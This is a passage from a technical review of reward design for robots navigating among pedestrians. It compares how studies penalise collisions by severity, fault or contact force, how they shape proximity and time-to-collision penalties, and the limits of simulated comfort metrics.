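This is the best evidence here that grading a penalty can reduce injuries, but it is weak. The graded reward uses the same formulas as the final score, so that policy trained on exactly what the test measured. It should not have done worse than the others in any row, and the row where it did suggests that chance in training can shift the results noticeably. Each reward produced only one policy, so a 14% difference could be due to chance. Porav and Newman give collision rates as numbers only for the graded policy (22% at half a second and 5% at 0.75 seconds), so it is hard to tell whether that policy hit people less often or more gently.

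An indoor robot could not use these curves unchanged. The pedestrian penalty is only 0.0014 at 1 m/s and 0.0019 at 2 m/s. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for giving up, the robot's expected reward is higher if it sets off, even with a 99% chance of hitting someone. The curve is based on road deaths, so it gives almost no weight to the broken shins and falls that a slow robot can cause.

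In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Cai and Hsu (2021) set LeTS-Drive's collision penalty at 1000(v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. Unlike Porav and Newman's penalty, this one has a fixed part, so even the lightest touch brings a penalty of 500. A collision at the car's top speed of 6 m/s brings 36,500. The car loses 4 points for each step it stands still, so one light touch is penalised as heavily as 125 steps of waiting.

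Such a steep penalty made learning harder because the expected total reward changes abruptly near a possible collision, and networks fit abrupt changes badly. Cai and Hsu therefore trained their network to predict the collision part of that total separately from the rest, and added the two predictions. Their experiments compare planning, learning and combinations of the two, so they don't show whether the v² term made collisions gentler.

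A more recent driving system puts severity mainly in a separate cost. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, keep a conventional reward for driving well and limit the average cost of a run. Whenever the policy exceeds this cost limit, training increases the weight on the cost. The cost depends on the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm rises along an S-shaped curve with the change in a person's velocity, which is

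Δv = closing speed × m_other / (m_self + m_other),

where m_self is the person's mass and m_other is the mass of whatever hits them. If a 20 kg robot used this formula, a 75 kg adult would take on 21% of the closing speed and a 15 kg child 57%. The formula therefore treats a collision with a child as worse without a hand-picked weight for children.

The full cost combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because the cost counts collisions that might happen, the car can learn from dangerous moments that end without contact. The cost was still close to zero at most steps, so Li and Okhrin had to replay the more informative steps more often during training.

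They trained the car on recorded American traffic and report lower risk than their baselines without worse driving. One comparison is with a "selfish" version that counts only the risk to the car itself. Both versions multiply probability by harm, so this comparison tests whose injuries should count, not whether weighting penalties by severity works better than counting collisions. The conventional reward also has graded penalties, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so severity enters the training twice.

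### Whom the robot hits

*Robot Navigation with Entity-Based Collision Avoidance Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2024) presents EB-CADRL, a system for delivery robots on pavements, with penalty weights chosen by hand for each kind of person. The collision penalty is 0.5 for an obstacle, 1 for an adult, 1.5 for a cyclist and 2 for a child. These values reflect how unpredictable each one is and how serious a collision would be, but they do not depend on speed. The proximity penalty also varies, starting at 0.1 m from adults. For cyclists and children, it starts at 0.2 m and rises twice as steeply.

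The order of these penalties is sensible, but even the largest is mild. Reaching the goal earns 1, plus up to 1 more for arriving early. A run that ends in a collision or a timeout still earns a reward equal to the fraction of the distance covered, so hitting a child halfway gives a total of −1.5, and hitting an obstacle halfway gives 0. Without discounting, a robot that could otherwise earn the full 2 has a higher expected reward from setting off than from staying put unless its chance of hitting a child halfway is above 57%.

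The researchers tested the robot in 1,000 simulated runs in which nobody reacted to it. Plain SARL never reached its goal, so it is more useful to compare EB-CADRL with SARL-GP, which adds a reward for getting close to the goal. SARL-GP and EB-CADRL both succeeded in 68.1% of runs, but collisions fell from 20.7% with SARL-GP to 6.8% with EB-CADRL, and collisions with children fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. The table also includes results from a second paper, published in December 2025, for which the same researchers retrained SARL and EB-CADRL on city maps and added a new system, HMP-DRL.

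| What the robot hit | EB-CADRL's penalty | SARL-GP, 2024 | EB-CADRL, 2024 | SARL, 2025 | EB-CADRL, 2025 | HMP-DRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.5 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Adult | 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Cyclist | 1.5 | 6.2% | 1.8% | 15.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Child | 2 | 2.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Collisions with obstacles fell by more than two thirds, while collisions with adults, which have twice the penalty, fell by only a quarter. If the grading alone had caused the improvement in 2024, collisions with obstacles should have fallen least, so something else must have contributed. Possible causes include EB-CADRL's new reward for arriving early and the label it receives for each person or object, which SARL-GP doesn't receive. The penalties probably all rose too. If SARL-GP kept SARL's penalty of 0.25, EB-CADRL's penalties are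 two to eight times as large.

Larger penalties for everything should make a robot more cautious, and the timeouts fit that explanation. The paper doesn't list them, but if every run ends in success, a collision or a timeout, SARL-GP timed out in 11% of runs and EB-CADRL in 25%. EB-CADRL had fewer collisions but more timeouts, and it did not reach the goal any more often. That is still better for the people around the robot, but a large flat penalty might have achieved the same.

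There is better evidence that EB-CADRL treats adults, cyclists and children differently at close range. In encounters closer than 30 cm, its average distance was 12 cm from adults, 15 cm from cyclists and 17 cm from children, compared with 13, 11 and 13 cm for SARL-GP. The paper's text describes the differences the other way round, but its table is clear. These differences match the proximity penalties, which are larger for cyclists and children, so they are not good evidence for the graded collision penalty.

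To see what the labels contribute, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky ran an ablation that removed only the labels and kept the graded reward. The robot succeeded in 50.1% of runs with labels and 44.8% without, and it hit children in 0.1% of runs in both versions. The simulated children overlap with adults in size and speed, so a robot without labels can only partly tell them apart. If grading by type were the main protection for children, removing the labels should have led to more collisions with them. However, these collisions were so rare in both versions that the test could easily have missed a difference.

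*Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. When they retrained EB-CADRL, it hit children only about a third less often than SARL did, but adults more than 60% less often. The 2024 comparison had found a 93% reduction for children, though with a different baseline and different streets.

HMP-DRL adds a conventional route planner, which places checkpoints every 15 m along the route to the goal. The robot earns 0.3 at each checkpoint and at least 3 at the goal. The collision penalties each rise by 0.5, to 1 for an obstacle, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a cyclist and 2.5 for a child. The penalty for hitting a child is now 2.5 times the penalty for hitting an obstacle, down from four times. On a 150 m route, the robot earns nearly 3 points from checkpoints, and if it hits a child just before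 the goal, its total before discounting is still above 1.

Success rose from EB-CADRL's 64.9% to 83.6%, and collisions with children fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. This time the ablation removed the checkpoint reward and kept every collision penalty. Success dropped to 61.5%, and collisions with children doubled to 0.8%, or eight in 1,000 runs instead of four. The difference is small, but it shows how a reward unrelated to severity could produce a change that looks like the effect of grading penalties by severity. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky also chose the best version of each policy with a score that counts a collision with a child eight times as heavily as one with an obstacle, so severity influenced the selection as well as the training.

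### Whose fault the collision was

EB-CADRL gives the same penalty whether the robot runs into a child or a child runs into the side of a stationary robot. In the July 2026 study by Vaglio and colleagues, the penalty depends on the robot's responsibility for the collision. A collision is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is in its frontal zone, which reaches 1.5 m ahead and 45° to either side. The robot loses 50 points for an active collision and 3.5 for any other contact with a person, which counts as passive. It loses 30 points for hitting an obstacle and 9 for running out of time. While someone is in the frontal zone, it gets a small reward for standing still and a small penalty for moving.

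The simulated people didn't react to the robot during training but did during testing. The researchers trained the same network on the same reward with three learning algorithms and tested each at seven top speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. With the best algorithm, PPO, active collisions stayed close to zero at every speed. With the worst, TQC, they rose to nearly 20% at 2 m/s, and the success rate fell from above 90% to below 80%. Passive collisions were rare at all speeds.

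In a larger comparison with top speeds drawn from the same range, PPO reached the goal in 95.1% of runs. It had active collisions, which include hitting obstacles, in 3.3% of runs, passive collisions in 0.9% and timeouts in 0.7%. The other two algorithms had active collisions in 10.1% and 14.6% of runs. A robot trained with PPO among people shaped like discs, instead of pairs of moving feet, had active collisions in 24.5%. None of these differences came from the penalties, so a difference in performance between two systems is not enough to show that the reward caused it.

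A rule based on fault has a clear attraction, because a robot that has stopped can't do much about someone walking into it. The objection is that the light penalty covers far more than that case. It also applies to anyone beside or behind a moving robot, so the robot may learn to ignore them. The numbers support this concern in several situations:

- A robot about to hit a wall loses 30 points. If it swerves into a person outside its frontal zone instead, it loses 3.5.
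- A robot that can't reach its goal loses 9 when time runs out. If someone bumps into it first, the run ends and it loses only 3.5.
- A robot about to hit someone ahead can turn until that person is more than 45° off its heading, which makes the collision passive. At its maximum turning rate this takes at most 0.8 seconds.
- Braking from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s before an unavoidable frontal collision makes no difference to the collision penalty, because the robot must slow to 0.1 m/s to qualify for the lower one.

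Vaglio and colleagues justify the light penalty by saying that the robot could not reasonably anticipate people approaching from the side or behind. But in their simulator the laser scanner covers the full circle and the policy receives the last three scans, so the robot often has enough information to anticipate them.

The test results show no sign that the robot neglects passive collisions. Its passive collision rate of 0.9% was the lowest of the eight methods compared, though three others were close, one at 1.0% and two at 1.2%. But people in these tests could see the robot and move out of its way, which would hide much of any neglect. Repeating the tests with people who don't react would be more informative, as would training a second robot with equal penalties for active and passive collisions. A safer version of the rule would apply the light penalty only when the robot has already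 stopped, and make that penalty larger than the timeout penalty so that the robot never gains by letting someone walk into it.

The researchers also ran the trained policy, without further training, on a real robot, a TurtleBot 4 with a laser scanner about 15 cm above the floor. The robot drove between waypoints indoors while five or six people walked around. They report that it usually steered around people early and stopped only when someone blocked every way past. The paper gives no counts of runs or contacts, so the trial shows that the policy works on a real robot but not how often the robot would touch someone.

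### Contact force

A designer could also count only contacts above a certain force. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that steers a wheeled robot around obstacles, and counts a run as a collision when the contact force exceeds 200 N. In 2,048 simulated runs at up to 0.5 m/s, the robot reached its goal in 87.3%, collided in 10.6% and stalled or ran out of time in 2.0%. All the obstacles were fixed cylinders and walls, so the results don't show how the policy would perform around people. The paper describes the training reward as 14 terms for reaching the goal, safety and smooth movement, but does not link any of them to force.

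If a penalty applied only above 200 N, a push of 199 N would bring no penalty and one of 201 N would bring all of it, a weakness shared by any sharp cut-off. The same force can also come from very different speeds. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kg would reach 200 N at about 0.95 m/s against a free hand and at 0.19 m/s against a trapped one, calculated with the hand stiffness and spring formula from the industrial safety limits. Simulators that calculate contact forces make force-based penalties possible, but the forces depend on how stiff the designer makes the simulated surfaces.

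### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could test whether grading helps by training EB-CADRL twice, once with its graded penalties and once with a flat penalty of the same average size. Everything else, including the labels, the proximity penalties and the goal reward, would stay the same. If the robot trained with graded penalties hit fewer children without timing out more often, the improvement would be due to grading.

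The mean of EB-CADRL's four penalties is 1.25, but the robot doesn't hit all four types equally often. The average penalty was 0.96 over the collisions in its 2024 test, and would have been 1.07 over SARL-GP's mix of collisions. The mix also changes as the robot learns, so no single flat penalty matches the graded average throughout training. It would be better to train versions with flat penalties at several levels, from 0.5 to 2, and compare the graded robot with whichever of them has the same success rate. The version with a flat penalty of 2 is especially important, because if it protects children just as well as the graded robot and reaches its goal as often, there is no reason to penalise other collisions less.

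A further check would keep the four penalties but reverse their order, with 2 for an obstacle and 0.5 for a child. If collisions with children still fell compared with SARL-GP, the order could not be the reason. Grading penalties by severity should change the mix of collisions, with fewer serious ones and possibly more minor ones. A fall in every type suggests larger penalties overall or some other improvement.

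Such a study would need several training runs for each version, since one run can do well by chance. It would also need far more than 1,000 tests, because reliably distinguishing a 0.2% rate of collisions with children from a 0.4% rate takes about 12,000 test runs for each version. For penalties that grow with speed, the researchers would also have to record the speed of every impact and score the results with an injury measure that neither robot trained on.

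## Simulation experiments on penalties for closeness and near misses

Proximity penalties apply before any contact. Depending on the formula, they are based on distance alone, the speed of approach, the time left before contact, or how erratically a person is moving. In simulation, most of these penalties make a robot keep further from people, but it is much harder to tell whether the benefit of the extra distance outweighs the drawbacks.

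### Whether a larger collision penalty would be enough

In *Realtime Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots in Dense Crowds*, Liang, Patel and colleagues (2020) argued that a collision penalty teaches a robot not to collide but doesn't specifically teach it to keep a safe distance. They therefore also penalized the robot in proportion to how close it was to the nearest obstacle. They did not test this term separately, so their results don't rule out the simpler option of using only a much larger collision penalty.

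Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a closeness penalty with a simulated robot arm and no people. The arm had to reach a target beyond two upright pillars, each 3 cm in radius, that it could not sense. The pillars stood in the same places in every run, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm, so the policy could learn their positions from the penalties alone. A small penalty for every step favoured short paths. The penalty for touching a pillar was 0.2 per step. The closeness penalty began 8 cm from a pillar's surface and was 1.5 × (1 − d/0.08)² per step, where d is the distance to the surface in metres.

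Hao then tested the trained policies on thicker pillars, which only a policy that left some clearance could pass safely. The last three columns give the share of runs that reached the target without contact.

| Reward | Policies trained | Smallest gap, 3 cm pillars | 3 cm pillars | 4 cm pillars | 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
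| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and closeness term | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 changed almost nothing, and multiplying it by 50 helped only some of the policies. The closeness term never exceeds 1.5 per step for one pillar, far less than either of the increased collision penalties, so its shape must matter more than its size. A collision penalty is the same everywhere outside the pillar, so the shortest path that avoids it skims the pillar's surface.

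This result may not fully apply to crowds. A collision penalty rewards keeping a distance wherever being close makes a collision more likely. With the largest penalty, the arm kept a gap of about 17 mm, close to the 15 mm that a pillar could drift. People can step sideways by half a metre in a second, so a collision penalty alone should produce a much wider margin around them. SARL avoided everyone in its invisible-robot tests without any proximity penalty.

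The experiment has other limits. The simulation let the arm pass through a pillar and carry on, because in early trials where contact ended the run, policies without the closeness term ended up colliding every time. Hao tested only two larger penalties in full, and can't rule out that an even larger one would work.

With the closeness term, however, paths were 19% longer, and 5.7% of runs with 3 cm pillars ended short of the target without touching anything. Doubling the term's weight widened the gap to 68 mm, but 3 of 10 policies then failed to learn the task. When the penalty started at distances from 4 to 10 cm, the arm settled at about 60% of that distance, because a squared penalty is very small near its outer edge. To keep a robot half a metre away, a designer should probably start such a penalty well beyond that distance.

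### A straight line inside a fixed radius

The most common proximity penalty increases linearly as the gap between robot and person shrinks below the discomfort distance. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still uses the standard version, which starts at 0.2 m. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) starts the penalty at 0.25 m and makes it much steeper, while *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a benchmark, starts it at 0.9 m with a gentle slope.

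| Penalty term, gap d in metres | Starts at | Goal reward | Largest penalty per step | As a share of the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 + d/2 | 0.2 m | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 × (d − 0.25) | 0.25 m | 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 × (d − 0.9) | 0.9 m | 20 | 0.45 | 2% |

The widest radius has the weakest penalty, so the radius alone is a poor measure of how strict a reward is. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) uses the same 0.9 m formula as the benchmark but counts a collision when the distance equals the robot's radius. It apparently measures from the robot's centre, so the real gap is smaller.

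The 0.9 m formula also has a larger effect than the table suggests. The robot earns 3.2 for each metre of progress towards its goal, but only while nothing is within 0.9 m. If it covers one metre within 0.9 m of someone at 1 m/s, in quarter-second steps, it misses 3.2 in progress reward and loses at most 1.8 in penalties. The missed reward is the same at any speed, so unlike a penalty per step, it doesn't encourage the robot to hurry past. But obstacles count as well as people, so if walls are obstacles, a robot of 0.3 m radius earns nothing for progress anywhere in a corridor narrower than 2.4 m.

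Some designers use a constant penalty instead of one that grows as the robot gets closer. *SINRL* (2025) restates a reward by Flögel and colleagues in which each person has their own radius. The robot loses a fixed amount at every step inside it, and a further amount that grows with the difference between its velocity and the person's. The fixed part is the same at 10 cm as at 30 cm if both are inside the radius, so it gives the robot a reason to move away only if doing so takes it out of the radius.

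### Relative velocity

A robot one metre from someone is in a very different situation if the two are closing fast than if they are walking apart. Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a penalty around this difference. For each person, they take the velocity relative to the robot, with magnitude v, and split the distance between the two centres into a part x along that velocity and a part y across it. When the two are approaching, the size of the penalty is based on

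A × exp(−c[x²/(1 + v)^1.8 + y² × (1 + v)^0.2]).

The constants A and c make the penalty match the standard reward's penalty of 0.25 at contact and fade out at a gap of 0.2 m when the two agents are not moving relative to each other. As v rises, the penalised area stretches along the line of approach. In the paper's example, two agents of 0.5 m radius walk straight at each other at 1.5 m/s each. The penalty starts at a gap of about 3.2 m and reaches its cap of 0.24 at 2.5 m, the distance both need to react and stop. Every step inside 2.5 m is therefore penalised almost as much as a collision.

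When agents pass to one side, however, the formula narrows the penalised area as speed rises, because the factor on y grows. In the same example, the area's edge moves in from 20 cm to about 4 cm, so two agents could pass 5 cm apart at a relative speed of 3 m/s without penalty. The standard reward would penalise that pass. Volunteers wanted more room from a faster robot, so this formula is better understood as a measure of collision risk than of comfort.

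Maddumage and colleagues trained four systems twice, once with the standard reward and once with their own relative-velocity reward. LSTM-RL processes people one at a time in order of distance, and SOADRL has an extra input for fixed obstacles. Training used five simulated people, who did not always notice the robot, and testing used up to 20, with 500 runs at each crowd size. Each cell gives the success rate with the standard reward, then with the relative-velocity reward.

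| System | 5 people | 10 people | 15 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 89%, 90% | 67%, 68% | 41%, 49% | 32%, 34% |
| LSTM-RL | 99%, 97% | 82%, 89% | 53%, 68% | 34%, 42% |
| SARL | 98%, 99% | 91%, 93% | 69%, 76% | 44%, 59% |
| SOADRL | 88%, 92% | 71%, 69% | 51%, 43% | 34%, 25% |
| SOADRL, retrained with obstacles | 87%, 91% | 73%, 76% | 57%, 58% | 40%, 37% |

The gains are largest in crowds bigger than any the robot trained with, except for SOADRL, which did worse there. Maddumage and colleagues suspect that training in open space left its obstacle input untrained. Further training among fixed obstacles removed most of the deficit. They report a single result for each combination and no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

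They also report the shortest time to collision in each run, averaged over runs. It rose under the new reward for CADRL, SARL and SOADRL and fell slightly for LSTM-RL. This score may be misleading. As the crowd grew from 5 to 20 people, CADRL's success rate under the standard reward fell from 89% to 32%, yet its average time to collision improved from 3.0 to 3.6 seconds. This may be because failed runs end early, leaving less time for close encounters.

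### Smooth fields around each person, and a comparison of four rewards

Soualhi and colleagues replaced the sharp edge of a discomfort distance with a smooth field based on Hall's four zones. Each person's field is a sum of four bell curves,

Σ Aₖ × exp(−(d − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²),

where d is the distance from the person. The curves peak at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 m, with heights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the field is strongest at the person's own position and fades over several metres. The program adds up everyone's fields, squeezes the sum to below 1, and averages it over a disc of 5 m radius around the robot. The reward is the change in this average from one step to the next, multiplied by −15.

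The averaging weights fall off very slowly with distance from the robot, with a standard deviation of 3.3 m. One person's contribution to the penalty rises by only about 8% as the distance between their centre and the robot's shrinks from 1.5 m to 0.6 m. This increase reduces the reward by about 0.07, compared with a goal reward of 10. The penalty therefore depends much more on how many people are within a few metres than on how close the nearest one is.

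To test the reward, Soualhi and colleagues trained two existing systems, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, on each of four rewards. One had no term for closeness, and the others added a distance-based term by Nishimura and Yonetani, the relative-velocity term, or the Gaussian field. Everything else stayed the same. They trained each combination three times from different random seeds and tested every policy on the same 100 runs, among 15 simulated people steered by ORCA. The scenes included a circle, where people cross through the middle, and a corridor that everyone shares.

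| Scene and system | Closeness term | Success | Collisions | Smallest distance | Time to collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, AttnGraph | None | 83% | 13% | 0.48 m | 1.83 s | 11.5 s |
| Circle, AttnGraph | Distance | 81% | 16% | 0.53 m | 1.86 s | 11.0 s |
| Circle, AttnGraph | Relative velocity | 86% | 13% | 0.55 m | 1.69 s | 11.3 s |
| Circle, AttnGraph | Gaussian | 87% | 12% | 0.65 m | 2.38 s | 12.0 s |
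| Circle, MultiSoc | None | 88% | 11% | 0.48 m | 1.75 s | 10.7 s |
| Circle, MultiSoc | Distance | 81% | 16% | 0.46 m | 1.75 s | 10.7 s |
| Circle, MultiSoc | Relative velocity | 85% | 13% | 0.55 m | 1.94 s | 10.8 s |
| Circle, MultiSoc | Gaussian | 89% | 10% | 0.58 m | 2.19 s | 11.7 s |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | None | 72% | 27% | 0.16 m | 0.79 s | 13.4 s |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | Distance | 67% | 31% | 0.34 m | 1.27 s | 13.5 s |
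| Corridor, AttnGraph | Relative velocity | 59% | 37% | 0.35 m | 1.30 s | 12.8 s |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | Gaussian | 74% | 23% | 0.67 m | 1.96 s | 14.4 s |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | None | 60% | 38% | 0.19 m | 0.77 s | 12.4 s |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | Distance | 66% | 33% | 0.35 m | 1.71 s | 12.6 s |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | Relative velocity | 77% | 19% | 0.61 m | 1.88 s | 15.1 s |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | Gaussian | 80% | 20% | 0.71 m | 2.13 s | 14.5 s |

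The Gaussian field gave the largest distances and the longest times to collision in all four settings. In AttnGraph's circle runs, distance rose by 17 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm between training runs, so the effect is almost certainly real. Success rose by 20 points for MultiSoc in the corridor, but by only one to four points in the other three settings, which is close to the variation between training runs. Travel took 4% to 17% longer. The robots took wider routes around the edge of the crowd, as one would expect from a penalty that reflects how crowded the surroundings are.

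The relative-velocity results show the risk of testing a reward on only one system. In the same corridor, the same term raised AttnGraph's collision rate from 27% to 37% and lowered MultiSoc's from 38% to 19%. Both changes are well outside the variation between training runs. The term may have had less influence here than in its original setting. Soualhi and colleagues kept its published settings, and if the cap of 0.24 was among them, the penalty was ten times smaller relative to a goal reward of 10.

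The distance and time-to-collision scores come only from successful runs. Excluding collisions makes some sense, because their distance of zero would dominate the average. But with the relative-velocity term, AttnGraph's smallest distance in the corridor appeared to double, from 0.16 to 0.35 m, while the robot hit people more often. Distance scores can therefore mislead unless they are read alongside the collision rate.

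Soualhi and colleagues also varied the weight of the Gaussian term in the circle scene. Larger weights steadily increased the robot's distance from people and reduced the time it spent within 0.45 m of them. Beyond some point, success fell because the robot avoided gaps it could have used.

### Fields that depend on which way a person is walking

Planners with hand-written rules often stretch the field in front of a walking person. Soualhi and colleagues found that a field aligned with each person's direction of motion trained less well than a circular one. With AttnGraph, the robot's success rate was 85% with the aligned field and 87% with the circular one. Its smallest distance from people was 0.57 m with the aligned field and 0.65 m with the circular one, and it spent 11.7% and 6.6% of the time, respectively, within 0.45 m of someone. With MultiSoc, the success rates were almost equal,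 but the circular field again kept the robot further away. The aligned field did not reduce the time spent within 0.45 m compared with having no closeness term.

Their explanation is that an aligned field rotates whenever a person turns, which makes the reward noisy and hard to learn from. That is plausible, but the averaging over a 5 m disc could also explain the result. Stretching a field by a metre or so in one direction barely changes so broad an average, so the robot may have received little information about direction. Under both versions, the robots came close to people in front and behind about equally often, which is consistent with either explanation.

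A direction-dependent penalty can change a robot's behaviour in other conditions, as RLSLM's did around one person standing still. The result from August 2026 therefore applies only to what is easy to learn with one kind of reward in a dense crowd, not to people's comfort. Comfort did depend on direction in the experiments with volunteers, although their results differ on which direction is worse.

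### Time to collision

Distance doesn't measure how long anyone has left to react. Traffic-safety researchers have long used time to collision to judge how severe a near miss was, but Jafari and colleagues point out that robotics adopted it only recently. Strictly defined, time to collision is infinite whenever the robot and the person would miss each other, even by a centimetre, so Jafari and colleagues divide distance by closing speed instead.

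Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, use this closing-speed version to train a service robot. The formula is exact for a head-on approach and otherwise predicts contact too early, because at constant velocities a gap never shrinks faster than it does at the start. They divide the gap between surfaces by the closing speed, whereas Jafari and colleagues divide the whole distance between centres. If a robot of 0.35 m radius and a person of 0.3 m radius have centres 1 m apart and are closing at 1 m/s, the two formulas give 0.35 seconds and 1 second. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be used unchanged in the other's formula.

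TASC's penalty starts when the time to collision, t, falls below 2.5 seconds, and is 3 × (0.5 − t/5) per second. If a robot heads straight for someone and turns aside at a gap of half a metre, the total penalty before discounting is about 0.7 at a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, 1.2 at 1 m/s and 1.5 at 2 m/s. The penalty is larger for a faster approach, whereas a plain distance penalty would be smaller. A robot that travels alongside someone at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so it receives no time-to-collision penalty, however close it is. TASC covers that case with a second penalty based on distance, which starts at 2 m between centres and rises with the square of closeness to 7 per second at contact.

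Malmir and colleagues trained four policies with time to collision and four without. Those without it succeeded 4 to 7 percentage points less often. Time to collision is part of both the robot's observations and its reward, so the difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The observation may account for much of the difference, because the simulator adds noise to the positions the robot receives but computes time to collision from the exact positions.

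The full system still hit people in 4.5% of runs with five pedestrians and 17.4% with ten, but timed out in fewer than 0.5%. Timeouts and collisions both carry a terminal penalty of 50, which Malmir and colleagues acknowledge reduces safety. The closeness penalties over a whole pass are small compared with the terminal penalty, so they can do little to keep a robot from moving too close to people when it is likely to run out of time.

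### A wider radius for unpredictable people

*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) varies the discomfort distance from person to person. Each simulated pedestrian moves partly by ORCA and partly at random, in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. A separate network estimates ρ from how a person moves, and the penalty for that person starts at a gap of ρ + 0.2 m. This distance is 20 cm for someone who follows ORCA exactly and 70 cm for the most erratic people in training, whose ρ is 0.5.

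The researchers added their changes to SARL one at a time. They tested each version in 100 scenes with up to 20 people, who used a mixture of steering rules that the robot had not trained with.

| Version | Success | Timeouts | Runs with a collision | Collisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, fixed 0.1 m radius | 74% | 0% | 26% | 153 |
| Erratic pedestrians added to training | 85% | 2% | 13% | 39 |
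| Estimate of unpredictability added | 75% | 5% | 20% | 84 |
| Widening radius added | 87% | 2% | 11% | 28 |

The paper's main result is an 82% reduction in collisions, but training among erratic pedestrians had already achieved a 75% reduction with the reward unchanged. The new radius matters most because it fixed a problem caused by telling the robot how unpredictable each person was. That information made the robot perform worse until the reward encouraged using it.

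It is also unclear how much of the last step came from varying the radius and how much from enlarging it, since the radius rose from 10 to 20 cm even for the most predictable person. Pohland and colleagues found that a policy trained with a fixed radius of zero collided often, and that policies trained with fixed radii above 10 cm often timed out. But those were ordinary SARL policies, trained without the erratic pedestrians. The missing comparison is a policy trained like the variable-radius one but with a fixed radius of, say, 45 cm.

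The researchers also tried the policy on a small wheeled robot. The robot kept further from people who stood still or stopped suddenly, because everyone in its training had kept moving, so stillness counted as unpredictable. This is cautious but could be a nuisance wherever people stand and talk. Pohland and colleagues also warn that a wider radius helps less in tight spaces, where the robot has no room to keep it, and suggest changing speed instead.

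### A reward that peaks at 1.2 metres

None of these penalties limits how far the robot can stay from people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, instead give a humanoid the most reward for being 1.2 m from a person. The term is 1.5 × exp(−α(d − 1.2)²), where d is the distance in metres and α sets how sharply the reward falls on either side of 1.2 m.

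Beyond 1.2 m, this reward rises as the robot approaches a person, so a robot walking past someone at 3 m could gain by moving closer and staying there. For comparison, following the commanded velocity perfectly earns 2. That may suit a robot that accompanies or talks to someone, but it makes little sense for one carrying laundry. Applying the term only inside 1.2 m would remove this incentive. Other parts of the reward, such as penalties for speed and acceleration towards the nearest surface, are easier to justify for a passing robot. A separate cost limit discourages coming within 0.8 m of anything.

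The published tests don't isolate the effect of the 1.2 m term. On a course of static obstacles, the full system spent 0.8 seconds within 0.6 m of an obstacle, compared with 1.2 seconds for a version without the comfort rewards. That version also appears to have had a simpler safety cost, so the two systems differed in at least two ways. The course also had no people for the 1.2 m term to respond to. In a scene with other moving humanoids, the full system succeeded in 86% of 30 trials and the simpler one in 70%, but the difference could come from either change.

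### Comfort scores without anyone to feel discomfort

Simulated pedestrians can't feel uncomfortable, so every comfort score in these experiments is a distance, a time or a count. Designers choose these scores, often using the same ideas that shaped the reward. A robot trained to stay out of Hall's zones should therefore do well on a test that measures time spent in them, even if real people wouldn't notice the difference.

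Ratings from people suggest that a larger distance from a robot doesn't always make them more comfortable. The Gaussian field increased AttnGraph's smallest distance in the circle from 0.48 to 0.65 m. Corridor values as low as 0.16 m imply that these distances are gaps between surfaces, so with the usual simulated discs the centres were already more than a metre apart. Walkers in Eindhoven reported no significant gain in comfort from an extra 10 cm once the centres were more than 90 cm apart. The increase in the corridor, from 0.16 to 0.67 m, starts well within the range where they did feel more comfortable with extra distance. Both increases improve the simulator's scores, but only the one in the corridor seems likely to matter much to people. This comparison is rough, because most simulated robots are faster than the one in Eindhoven.

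Simulated people also don't react the way uncomfortable people do. Someone who dislikes a robot's approach may stop, step back or turn to watch it, and each reaction changes what the robot should do next. ORCA pedestrians adjust their velocity smoothly and keep walking. A penalty that produces good scores among them could therefore make both the robot and the people hesitate in a real corridor.

The walking experiment by Jafari and colleagues is the closest thing so far to a direct test with people, but its time-to-collision controller was hand-written rather than learned. Soualhi and colleagues leave a study of people's preferences and trials on a real robot to future work. Having a robot pass the same volunteers at matched speeds under each of their four sets of trained policies would show which of the extra centimetres of distance people value.

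## Simulation experiments on excessive caution and ways to limit it

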